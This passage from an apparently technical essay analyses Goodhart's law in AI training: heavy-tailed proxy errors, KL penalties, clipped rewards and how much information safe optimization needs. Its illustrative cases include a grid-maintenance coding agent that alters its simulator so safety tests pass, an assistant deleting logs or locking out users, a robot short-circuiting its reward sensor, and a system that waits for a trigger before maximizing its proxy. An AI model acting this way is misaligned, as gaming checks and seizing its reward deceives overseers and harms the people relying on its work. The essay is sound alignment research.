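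For two power laws, the result depends on the difference between their exponents. Suppose P(V > x) shrinks like x^(−a) and P(X > x) like x^(−b). If a is less than b, nearly all very high scores come from high true utility, so the proxy becomes an excellent guide to it. If a is greater than b, the probability that a score of t comes from high utility is proportional to t^(b − a), but such an option has utility of about t. Average utility therefore still rises without limit if a − b is less than 1, and returns to its starting value if a − b is greater than 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's Theorem 5 lists the correlation as negative whenever a exceeds b, but their proof establishes the sign only when a − b exceeds 1. Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues begins to apply at the same threshold.

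El-Mhamdi and Hoang also computed average utility for log-normal error and found that it rose, fell and then rose again to a new high. They could not analyze this case theoretically and warn that the numbers may be unreliable. Log-normal error is subexponential, so if V is bounded, as it is in their example, Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues implies that any second rise is temporary and average utility eventually returns to 0.5.

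### Errors that depend on true utility

Without independence, even light-tailed errors can prevent true utility from rising. Kwa and colleagues give an example in a footnote, where true utility V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. This proxy is unbiased at every level of utility and perfectly accurate for excellent options.

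An option can pass a high threshold t because it is worth at least t, which has probability roughly e^(−t²/2), or because it is worth between −1 and 1 and has a large error, which has probability roughly e^(−t²/8). For large t, the second case is far more likely, so nearly all the options that pass are mediocre.

Kwa and colleagues state that average utility tends to 0, but the limit appears to be 1. A mediocre option with utility v needs an error of only t − v to reach the threshold t, and the probability of such an error is roughly proportional to e^(tv/4). As t grows, this factor shifts more of the probability toward options near the top of the interval. Average utility is about 0.77 at t = 20 and 0.96 at t = 100.

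The example still serves its purpose after the correction, because regret grows without bound while true utility can't rise above 1 in the limit. If the error had variance 4 everywhere and were independent of V, a fifth of any proxy gain would be a gain in true utility, which would keep rising forever. Removing the error from the best options eliminates that gain, because those options needed large positive errors to match the proxy scores of overrated mediocre ones.

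El-Mhamdi and Hoang's Theorem 6 shows that utility can also fall without limit. It states that there are distributions of V and X with

Var(V) = 1, and E[X | V = v] = 0 and Var(X | V = v) = ε² for every possible v,

such that the average true utility of the top fraction α goes to minus infinity as α goes to zero. The error looks equally well behaved at every level of utility, and ε can be as small as one likes, so the overall correlation between proxy and true utility can be arbitrarily close to 1.

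In the construction, −V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the best options are worth 0 and the average is −1. For an option worth v, the error takes a fixed negative value with probability ½. Otherwise it follows a power law, so that

P(X ≥ x | V = v) = ½ (η/x)^k for x ≥ η, with k = 3 + 1/(1 − v).

For each v, El-Mhamdi and Hoang choose η and the negative value so that the error has mean 0 and variance ε². The exponent k is 4 for the best options and approaches 3 for terrible ones, so worse options have slightly thicker tails.

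At a high threshold t, the number of remaining options worth v is roughly proportional to

e^v · e^(−(ln t)/(1 − v)).

The first factor reflects that worse options are rarer, and the second reflects that their thicker tails make them more likely to pass. The product is largest at v = 1 − √(ln t), which goes to minus infinity as t rises. Average utility may improve at first, but it eventually falls below any given number. This is the strongest of the three claims about loss, and here the proxy doesn't omit anything.

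The fall is very slow, though. With ε = 1, average utility drops from −1 to about −2 when the optimizer keeps roughly one option in 100 million. To bring it down to −10, the optimizer would have to keep roughly one in 10¹⁴⁵, which is more selective than any real search.

It can happen much faster if the error grows as options get worse. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* includes an exercise to construct an unbiased proxy whose optimization sends utility to minus infinity. One solution gives the utility V the density ½e^(−|v|) and makes the proxy exact for options worth 0 or more. For an option worth v < 0, the error is v² − v or its negative, with equal probability. Half of the options worth −10 then score 100, while a good option must be worth 100 to score as high. Keeping only options that score at least 25 leaves about one in 600, with an average utility of −6. Raising the threshold to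 100 leaves about one in 88,000, with an average of −11. Unlike in Theorem 6, the variance of the error is unbounded here, and an overseer who checked her ratings of bad options could notice how erratic they were.

### Two treatments without independence

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyzes two kinds of dependence and classifies the results mainly by what happens to true utility. It calls Goodhart's law benign if the correlation fades but average utility still approaches its maximum, weak if average utility stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong if it approaches the minimum. A return to the average counts as weak here, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang would call it strong if the correlation was negative on the way.

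In the first kind, V and X are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. If a is greater than b, then at a high threshold t, average utility is approximately

t · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

Average utility rises without limit whatever the covariance, so the result is benign. The condition that a exceeds b matters because it guarantees that a + c is positive. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, average utility is about −t/4 and falls without limit, even though every tail is light. But such a proxy correlates negatively with true utility from the start, and developers should be able to detect this with ordinary samples.

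In the second kind of dependence, utility V is exponential with mean 1, and options with lower utility tend to have larger errors. Over all options, the error follows a power law with P(X ≥ x) = (η/x)^(b−1), where b is now the shape of the tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that average utility at a high threshold t is approximately (η/t)^(b−1), which tends to 0 as t grows. This is strong Goodhart by their definition, but 0 is the lowest utility in the model, so the loss compared with the base policy can't exceed 1.

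They also conclude that a lighter tail makes utility fall faster. This is true at a fixed threshold t, but a high threshold is harder to reach when the tail is light. Average utility and the fraction of options that pass are both approximately (η/t)^(b−1), so the weight of the tail makes almost no difference at equal selectivity. For example, when the optimizer keeps the top 1%, average utility is about 0.01 whatever the value of b.

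### Where real errors might fall

The assumption that error is independent of true utility is mainly a mathematical convenience. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that complicated plans tend to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate, so true utility and error both vary more among them. A review published with *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* adds that a proposal containing superhuman manipulation would break the ordinary relationship between a plan's quality and its rating. Neither effect resembles independent noise. The essay suggests that dependence may sometimes help, for example because formal proofs are easy to check. But as the footnote example shows, rating the best options accurately isn't enough if mediocre ones can still get very high scores by mistake.

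Feedback may also produce heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the system has already shown. The proxy underestimated this effect but had a correlation of 0.8 with true utility across 100,000 versions of the algorithm. The best version had a true utility of 56,539, while the version with the highest proxy score had a true utility of 986. They present this as a suggestive example, and they built the simulation to include the feedback they were worried about.

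Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a much broader conclusion. They argue that error is unavoidable, because developers can't specify exactly what they want and training never fully achieves the specified objective. They think strong optimization plausibly leads by default to strong Goodhart, in which utility falls, possibly without limit. Because nobody can locate in advance the point where utility starts to fall, they want a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI.

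The theorems don't establish that default. Independent error never lowers utility below its starting average, and utility can fall without limit only if large overestimates are concentrated among very bad options. Maier and colleagues' claim about the turning point is better supported. In the example with plans worth 0 or 10, anyone who examined a few hundred errors would judge the power-law error to be the safest of the three, and the problem would appear only under much stronger selection.

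Dependence between error and utility can do harm even when the scores are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this dependence explains why true performance declined in earlier experiments, although the reward models they measured appeared light-tailed.

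## Does a penalty for departing from a base policy limit the loss?

Selecting options by score alone takes no account of how unusual they are. Language-model developers often add the KL penalty described earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual objective, which is to find the policy π that maximizes

E[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

As before, U is the proxy reward and π₀ is the base policy. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. A language model writes its answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the training program takes the token's log-probability under the policy being trained, subtracts its log-probability under π₀, multiplies the result by β, and deducts that from the reward. The reward model usually gives its score only at the end of the answer.

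Kwa and colleagues say the penalty is mainly meant to limit the effect of errors in the reward model by keeping the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on.

Suppose a policy raises the probability of one answer from q to p and leaves the relative probabilities of all other answers alone. The KL divergence is then

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If the base policy gives an answer one time in a million, the penalty for giving it 1% of the time is 0.08 nats, and the penalty for giving it every time is 13.8 nats. The penalty is infinite for an answer that the base policy never gives. But the penalty doesn't depend on how much harm an answer does, and it grows only with the logarithm of the answer's rarity under the base policy. With a limit of 10 nats, a policy can give a one-in-a-billion answer about half the time.

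### Unlimited proxy reward for almost no divergence

Let Q be any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that for any number M, however large, and any ε above zero, however small, some distribution P has a mean above M and a KL divergence from Q below ε.

To construct P, choose a high threshold t, raise the total probability of outcomes above t to c/t, and scale down the rest to make room. Each outcome above t is worth more than t, so together they add more than c to the mean, however high the threshold is. The KL divergence is at most about

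(c/t) · ln(1/Q(U > t)).

For a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

For example, suppose the proxy reward exceeds u with probability u^(−3) under the base policy, for u ≥ 1, so its mean is 1.5. Let t = 1,000 and c = 10. The base policy scores above 1,000 once in a billion answers, and the new policy does so once in a hundred. Those answers score 1,500 on average, so the mean proxy reward rises by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. The table compares this with higher thresholds. Its last column gives the largest gain any policy could achieve at the same divergence if the reward had a standard normal distribution under the base policy.

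| t | c | Share of answers above t | Gain in proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) | Largest gain if normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 | 0.024 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,500 | 0.034 | 0.26 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 15,000 | 0.0005 | 0.03 |

The normal reward gains so little because raising its mean by m takes at least m²/2 nats. Theorem 2 generalizes this to any reward that is light-tailed under the base policy. For such a reward, limiting the KL divergence also limits the mean, which returns to the base policy's value as the divergence goes to zero. An exponential reward with mean 1 is a borderline case. With c = 10, the construction has a KL divergence of about 10 nats at any high threshold, because the logarithm grows in proportion to t.

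Theorem 3 extends the construction from reward distributions to policies, provided that each action has only one possible result and the reward depends only on the final state. Language models meet both conditions, because each action appends a token and the reward model scores the finished text. One can therefore multiply the probability of every answer above the threshold by one factor and of every other answer by another, then work out the next-token probabilities that produce this mix. In the first row of the table, the factors are 10 million and 0.99. Because the factors depend only on the score, the divergence between the two policies' answers is no larger than the divergence between their rewards.

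Corollary 1 combines these results to show that if true utility is light-tailed and errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, there is a sequence of policies whose expected proxy reward goes to infinity while their KL divergence from the base policy goes to zero. Their true utility approaches a value no higher than the base policy's.

### Does training find these policies, and do they do harm?

The result for true utility would hold even with a perfect reward. If utility is standard normal under the base policy, no policy within 0.0003 nats of the base policy can raise expected utility by more than 0.024. The corollary also shows that a high proxy reward and a small divergence together are no evidence of improvement.

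It also doesn't show that training finds such policies. With a heavy-tailed proxy, the penalized objective has no maximum for any β, because the reward can grow without limit at a negligible penalty. The policy that training produces therefore depends on the path training takes. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both go to infinity, in which case true utility might rise too.

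The corollary also doesn't show that utility falls. If both tails of true utility are light, a policy with a tiny divergence can't change it much in either direction. If the lower tail is heavy, utility can fall without limit. Suppose every answer with a score above 1,000 does harm equal to its score, so that V = −U for those answers. The policies in the table then lower true utility by about 15, 15, 1,500 and 15,000, and further policies lower it without limit while the divergence goes to zero. This requires the reward model to give its highest scores to disastrous answers, which a heavy tail alone doesn't imply.

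One reader objected that developers would notice, because training usually has to try an extreme answer before it can reinforce it, and a score large enough to change the average should stand out as an outlier. The respondent conceded that detection would be difficult but not impossible, and suggested that future systems might optimize in ways people can't observe, for example by simulating situations internally. The objection seems strong for current methods. In the first row of the table, one answer in a hundred scores above 1,000, when the usual average is 1.5. Training might not even reach that point, since the base policy produces such an answer only once in a billion attempts.

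Some developers adjust β to keep the divergence near a fixed target. Kwa and colleagues think true utility would then probably end up close to the base policy's. They imagine a system that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme those exploits are. Suppose exploits occur once in 1,000 answers and the proxy reward follows the power law above. Making the exploits ten times as extreme adds about 0.007 nats of divergence. If the system has used 0.85 nats to raise a normally distributed quality by 1.3 points, it can offset that addition by giving up 0.005 points of quality. It gains far more proxy reward than it loses, so it repeats the exchange until little of the quality gain remains. This is a plausible argument about a toy model, and it assumes that the scores have no ceiling.

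Laidlaw and colleagues proposed penalizing changes in the situations a policy reaches rather than in its actions, because one unusual action can lead to very different situations. Kwa and colleagues note that the weakness they found remains if this penalty uses KL divergence.

### Independent errors with light tails

The penalty does better when errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility. As in the example of the peculiar answer, the optimal policy reweights each answer by exp(U/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the base policy as a prior and the optimal policy as what remains after updating on the reward. With U = V + X, the factor splits into two:

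exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β).

If true utility V and error X are independent under the base policy, they remain independent under the optimal policy, and the error doesn't affect the distribution of V. For any penalty weight β, the optimal policy therefore has the same true utility as it would without the error. As β goes to zero, probability moves toward the highest values of V. If V has no upper bound, its average goes to infinity (Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues).

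The theorem assumes only that both quantities are light-tailed, but the argument requires a slightly stronger condition, that the average of exp(U/β) under the base policy is finite for every β. For example, if the reward is exponential with mean 1, no optimal policy exists when β is 1 or less.

Independent errors still reduce average utility when developers limit the divergence instead of fixing β. Suppose utility V is standard normal and the error is normal with variance 4. For a given β, average utility is 1/β with or without the error, but the error raises the KL divergence from 1/(2β²) to 5/(2β²). With a limit of 10 nats, the policy that maximizes the proxy reaches an average utility of 2.0, while one that maximizes an error-free reward reaches 4.5.

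If the errors depend on utility, the second factor can undo the benefit. In the previous section's example, where only mediocre options had errors, average utility again approaches 1 instead of infinity as β goes to zero.

### Bounded and clipped rewards

Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents their catastrophic case. If the developers in the power-law example cap scores at 100, a policy can no longer gain much from very rare answers. To raise the average by 10 while otherwise behaving like the base policy, it must give top-scoring answers at least a tenth of the time. It would then diverge from the base policy by about 1.1 nats, and people would be far more likely to notice.

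The limit has to apply to each answer's reward. If developers instead apply a bounded function to the average reward and subtract the KL divergence, the highest-scoring policies raise the average until the function is almost flat, with a divergence close to zero. If true utility is light-tailed, it then stays close to the base policy's.

Bounding a reward can also introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. Suppose it earns 1 on each of 99 days and loses 500 on the hundredth, for a total loss of 401. If the developers clip each day's reward to the range from −1 to 1, the agent's total reward is 98. Clipping works better when rare large values are mistakes in the proxy than when they are real gains and losses.

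Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several transformations of a learned reward on a small language model, Gemma2-2B, in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. Another language model judged the results. With the original reward, the trained model won only 0.1% of comparisons with its starting point, after a correction for answer length. The best transformation subtracted a reference answer's score from an answer's score and applied a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises quickly at first and then levels off. The model trained on this reward won 70.8%. Limiting scores to within one standard deviation of their running mean gave a win rate of 0%, so a bound alone doesn't guarantee a good result. Increasing the KL penalty tenfold and putting a fixed ceiling on the reward each improved the win rate.

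One simple bounded reward is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for all others. With this reward, the KL-penalized optimum multiplies the probabilities of all accepted answers to a question by the same factor, a fact that Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) use in *Wrong the Same Way*. Suppose the base policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and 10% of the time gives a wrong answer that the checking program accepts. As the penalty weight β goes to zero, these shares rise to 80% and 20%. Accuracy and the rate of wrongly accepted answers both double, so wrong answers remain a fifth of all accepted answers.

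Actual training can depart from this optimum because it changes parameters that affect many questions. Li and colleagues trained a small network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer per problem. At the start, wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers. Their share fell to 2.5% when the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem. When it was the same for every problem, rewarding it on one problem also made it more likely on the others, and the share ended at 16% on average. With a higher learning rate, the share rose 60 percentage points above its starting value.

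### How well the penalty works in practice

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* tests the effect of heavy tails by raising the size of each score from a small reward model to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. This leaves the ranking of every pair of answers unchanged but makes extreme scores far more influential. A stronger reward model's ratings stood in for true utility. Under a KL penalty, these ratings rose and then collapsed. Under penalties that penalize large density ratios more heavily, they rose and leveled off. The heavy tails were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how common heavy tails are in practice.

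Extreme answers may incur too large a penalty to matter for some current reward models, as a calculation by Kwa and colleagues suggests. They searched for token sequences that the Starling reward model would score highly. Using the best one they found in 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base policy, because the base language model was so unlikely to generate it. The average reward would rise by less than 0.03. They did not search every possible sequence, so better exploits may exist.

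Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some recent projects omit the penalty when fixed rules determine the reward, because it slows training and may not improve the result. They warn that omitting it is riskier when the reward comes from a learned model or an AI judge. They instead penalize the size of the policy gradient, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the proxy reward. This outperformed a KL penalty in their experiments, but they don't show that it keeps a policy away from broad regions where the reward is wrong.

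*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty "a last-resort hedge" because it limits how far the policy can move but does not correct errors in the proxy. That description is fair, but the penalty can still be useful, especially where the base policy is safe and the developers don't know where the reward model is wrong.

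### When the base policy only imitates a trusted person

A penalty for departing from the base policy is most reassuring if the base policy is trustworthy. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study a base policy trained to imitate a trusted demonstrator.

Suppose the office's overseer never wipes the backups, but a model trained to imitate her does so with probability one in 1,000. The model is a good imitation by the usual measure, because the KL divergence of the overseer from the model is only 0.001 nats. But a policy identical to the model has zero divergence from the model and infinite divergence from the overseer, because it sometimes wipes the backups and she never does. Keeping a policy close to the model therefore doesn't guarantee that it is close to the overseer.

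More demonstrations would lower the probability of wiping the backups in familiar situations. Cohen and colleagues prove that new situations remain a problem even for an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrator's behavior. The imitator gives each explanation a starting weight that halves with every additional bit in its program, then updates the weights based on what she does.

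A program that predicts the demonstrator well can be modified by adding an instruction to start maximizing the proxy reward once some event E occurs. If E has never occurred, the two programs have made identical predictions, so past data cannot favor either one. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the modified program keeps about a millionth of the original's weight. A system can therefore wait for E and then maximize the proxy for the rest of its existence, for a total penalty of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, even if the demonstrator would never behave this way.

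With more data, the system may have to wait for a more complex event, meaning one that takes more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. A developer could therefore loosen the limit on divergence only extremely slowly as data accumulate.

Cohen and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that near-maximal proxy reward is dangerous, for instance because a capable system could get it by taking control of its own reward. Their ideal imitator is also impossible to compute, so their theorem is only suggestive for neural networks.

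Researchers looked for a similar effect in practice by training a system to play the teacher in a text conversation. The language model Mixtral served as the base policy and also played the student, and the reward measured how positive the student's replies sounded. With a limit of 20 nats of divergence from the base policy over the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The first few silences used up much of the limit, but Mixtral itself then gave further silences a high probability, so staying silent added little divergence.

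With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher also fell silent often, though less consistently. That budget lets a policy always do something the base policy does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in the training data were repeatedly silent even that often. An AI judge preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 10-nat system 85% of the time, and to those of the 20-nat system 89% of the time. Because most of the divergence occurs early, a longer conversation can have a lower divergence per token and still be just as bad. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track total divergence.

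Changing the measure of distance doesn't necessarily help. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the base policy copies the demonstrator perfectly.

The proposed solution is a more cautious imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If the set includes the true model, the imitator never overestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take an action. Any policy within b nats of the imitator is then also within b nats of the demonstrator. So if she would never wipe the backups, a policy with a finite divergence from the imitator will never wipe them either.

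The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks for help. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the cubes of these probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so requests eventually become rare. However, nobody knows how to approximate this imitator well for large models. An ensemble of ordinary imitators might be a start, but where a mistake could be catastrophic, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one without a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities.

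## How much must a designer convey for optimization to be safe?

Designers can give the system more information about what people want instead of holding its policy close to a base policy. How much information the system needs depends on what the designers already know about the errors in the reward.

### When nothing is known about the errors

In their no-free-lunch theorem, Everitt and colleagues show that if every true reward function and every way of corrupting the observed reward is possible, no policy can bring its worst-case regret below half of the maximum.

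The proof pairs each possible world with an opposite one. In the opposite world, a state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r, and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step.

Suppose that over 100 steps the best policy in the first world earns 90 and the worst earns 10. In the opposite world the ranking is reversed, and a policy that earns G in the first world earns 100 − G. An agent that earns G in the first world has a regret of 90 − G there and G − 10 in the other. The two regrets add up to 80, so at least one of them is 40 or more. An agent that earns G = 50 has a regret of 40 in both worlds, which is the lowest possible worst-case regret.

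Everitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. The robot could bake cakes instead, but it can't tell from the rewards it observes whether the shower reward or the cake reward is false.

Some assumption about the errors is therefore necessary, but assuming that they are rare isn't enough. Everitt and colleagues construct environments in which the agent can reach any state and stay there, most states are good, and at most two are corrupt. When any of 100 states might be corrupt, an agent that maximizes observed reward can still lose an average of 0.99 per step. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly, because it has no way to learn which states are corrupt.

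A single error in a proxy can be enough to make optimizing it unsafe. In the simplest model that Cross and colleagues study, the world has finitely many states, and developers approve a proxy if it disagrees with true utility on no more than a given share of them. If no state's true utility reaches the highest possible score, a proxy can give that score to the worst state and be right about all the others. Only a test that allows no errors would exclude this proxy. In their example, a system controls railroad switches, and each additional switch doubles the number of configurations. With 30 switches there are about a billion configurations, and an error on one of them can make the system choose a crash. Like their result on trade-offs, this one proves only that such proxies exist.

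Better feedback can help more than a low error rate. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it gets no evidence against a falsely high reward. The robot could get such evidence if it could ask someone in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the true reward if it can observe each state's reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than twice as many states as can be corrupt. If at most three states are corrupt, observations from seven different states are enough, because at least four are correct and agree. The agent's average regret per step then goes to zero.

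This works for faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the agent is when it makes the observation. It wouldn't help in the office case, where the overseer would misjudge a misleadingly clean log wherever she read it. Everitt and colleagues also use quantilization to limit regret without extra feedback. Quantilization chooses at random among high-scoring options instead of taking the best one.

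### Rewarding outcomes and rewarding actions

Marklund and colleagues ask how many bits of information about true reward a proxy must contain for optimizing it to be safe. Their results apply to consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes, but not to deontological ones, which score actions. A consequentialist objective lets a designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but it gives the same score to every method that leads to the same outcome.

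The difference matters even when the designer wants the system to do nothing. An assistant rewarded for inaction at every step will stay idle, but if the office instead rewards an empty log at the end of the day, the assistant might delete the log or lock out anyone who could add to it.

In the model, an outcome is a complete record of future observations, such as every prompt, test result and log entry. Its true reward lies between −1 and 1. The designer sends a message about her preferences without knowing which environment the agent will face. The proxy reward depends on her preferences only through this message. The agent learns exactly how each policy affects the probability of each outcome and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

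The amount of information a designer conveys is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the length of the designer's message is fixed in advance, the mutual information can't exceed that length in bits.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe relative to two baselines. One, the contemporary value V₀, is the highest expected true reward of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the true reward. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm.

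The primordial value, V̄, is the highest expected true reward that a fully informed agent can produce by maximizing a reward function chosen without any such information. Suppose an extremely capable robot maximizes the output of an untrained network that scores camera images. It would rearrange the world to produce the highest-scoring images, which would probably leave little that people value.

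The safety threshold V†, below which performance is catastrophic, can lie anywhere between V̄ + σ/2 and V₀, where σ is the standard deviation of true reward in the second case. Marklund and colleagues illustrate catastrophic performance with a coding agent that maintains the software for an electric grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Random changes to the code would be much safer because nobody would accept them.

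In November 2026, the same researchers called the idea behind the lower baseline "problematic" because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would do. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* replaces it with the value of a sequence of states that is independent of people's preferences and has the shortest possible description as a probability distribution. In Minecraft, this might mean filling every cell of the world with a random block. That would destroy a city that players had spent years building, but the result would still be better than a city designed to horrify them. The upper baseline becomes the value of not deploying the agent. The degree of catastrophe is how far performance falls from the upper baseline toward the lower one, as a fraction of the distance between them.

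The change makes the definition easier to defend but hardly affects the theorem. Under the theorem's assumptions, any outcome chosen without information about true reward has the same expected reward, whether an optimizer or a random process chose it.

### The bound and its two factors

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. It also assumes that the outcomes an agent can bring about, and how reliably it can do so, are independent of which outcomes are good. If the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then the proxy must contain at least

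(1/p) · d(V† ‖ b) bits of information about the true reward, where b = V̄ + σ/2 and

d(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The first factor depends on attainability. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The number p is the highest attainability of any outcome. The second factor, d, is the KL divergence between two biased coins. It measures how much information it takes to turn a choice that succeeds with probability b into one that succeeds with probability a.

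Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a toy case. Every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe and, independently, one in 1,000 is attainable. We can generate the attainable outcomes by randomly dividing all outcomes into 1,000 groups and picking one group at random.

The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. Since the designer doesn't know which group it will be, the proxy's top choice must be safe in about half of the groups for the agent to be safe half the time. Raising the chance that one group's top choice is safe from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits. The groups share no outcomes and the rewards are independent, so information about one group is useless for the others, and the total is at least 2,330 bits. Dividing the bits unevenly among the groups doesn't lower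 this total, because d is convex.

The designer can come fairly close to this minimum with a simple list of 693 safe outcomes, which gives an even chance that at least one is attainable. The list takes about 5,600 bits if she encodes the gaps between safe outcomes efficiently. Marklund and colleagues compare it to a contingency plan, which needs many entries because most will turn out to be impossible.

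The next table shows the minimum for a safety threshold of 0.5.

| Highest attainability p | Minimum if b = 0.01 | Minimum if b = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 bits | 9.0 bits |
| 10⁻³ | 290 bytes | 1.1 kilobytes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 290 kilobytes | 1.1 megabytes |
| 10⁻⁹ | 290 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 290 terabytes | 1.1 petabytes |

The conclusion depends mostly on how hard it is for an agent to bring about any particular outcome. Making outcomes a thousand times harder to attain multiplies the requirement by a thousand, while making b ten thousand times smaller only about quadruples it.

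Whether these amounts are prohibitive depends on the source of the information. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so 290 megabytes would take at least 2.3 billion human comparisons. But 290 megabytes is small compared with the text developers use to train language models, and some of that text contains evidence about what people want.

If a designer conveys fewer bits than the minimum, expected true reward may be far below the threshold. With p = 10⁻⁹ and b = 0.01, the theorem's proof implies that conveying a billion bits can't raise expected true reward above about 0.28, and conveying a million can't raise it above about 0.014.

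Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the coding agent, estimating that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But picking out a safe outcome can take far less information than describing one in full. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough. The requirement reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are as rare as meaningful recordings among random strings terabytes long. Most of the information that rules out the random strings is general knowledge about the world, which a designer wouldn't have to supply as information about her preferences.

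### What if similar outcomes have similar values?

Independent rewards make learning from examples impossible. Two logs that differ by one typing error would have unrelated values, and a designer would learn nothing about the next log from a million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and partly relax the assumption in Theorem 2. They divide the outcomes into known cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same reward and rewards are independent across cells. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the attainability of the most attainable cell.

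They argue that this makes little difference. In their main case, each policy leads to exactly one outcome, and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. A cell is then no easier to reach than any outcome in it.

I don't find this convincing for the office. The assistant can't control what users type, so it has almost no chance of producing any particular log. Logs that differ only in what users typed are mutually exclusive, so the assumption that they are attainable together fails. The assistant may still be nearly certain to produce some log in which the software works and the backups are intact. If a cell of such logs has an attainability close to 1, the lower bound drops from billions of bits to a few.

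A weak lower bound doesn't show that a few bits are enough, though. The true requirement may depend on how many separate things people care about. If true reward depended on only 20 known yes-or-no features, the designer could list a value for each of the roughly one million combinations. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves a related result, that learning to choose answers under an unknown reward is impossible if the possible rewards allow arbitrarily large sets of independent preferences between pairs of answers. For AI systems that act in the world, nobody knows how many such preferences there are, and a designer may not be able to name them all.

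The other independence assumption is also doubtful. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that the present world contains information about what people want, partly because people have shaped it and evolved in it. For example, they need oxygen, and the air contains it. A reward for keeping the world roughly as it is might therefore do fairly well without any information about a particular designer's preferences. V̄, the value of the best uninformed reward, would then be close to V₀, and the bound would require very little information. The example of the empty log shows why such a reward might still fail with a very capable agent, which could find a harmful way to keep the world looking the same.

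*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an incomplete specification isn't necessarily unsafe, because the danger also depends on the task, the environment and what the system can do. For example, if the office assistant can only choose among ten approved updates, the designer can simply rank them.

The most important distinction is between rewarding outcomes and rewarding actions. By definition, one fixed policy achieves V₀ without any information about the environment or true reward. A designer who could reward following that policy would stay above the threshold without conveying anything about her preferences. Under the theorem, she must convey so much because she has to reward outcomes instead. However, a policy that achieves only V₀ may be as useless as the robot lying on the floor.

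### Bounded rewards and perfect maximizers

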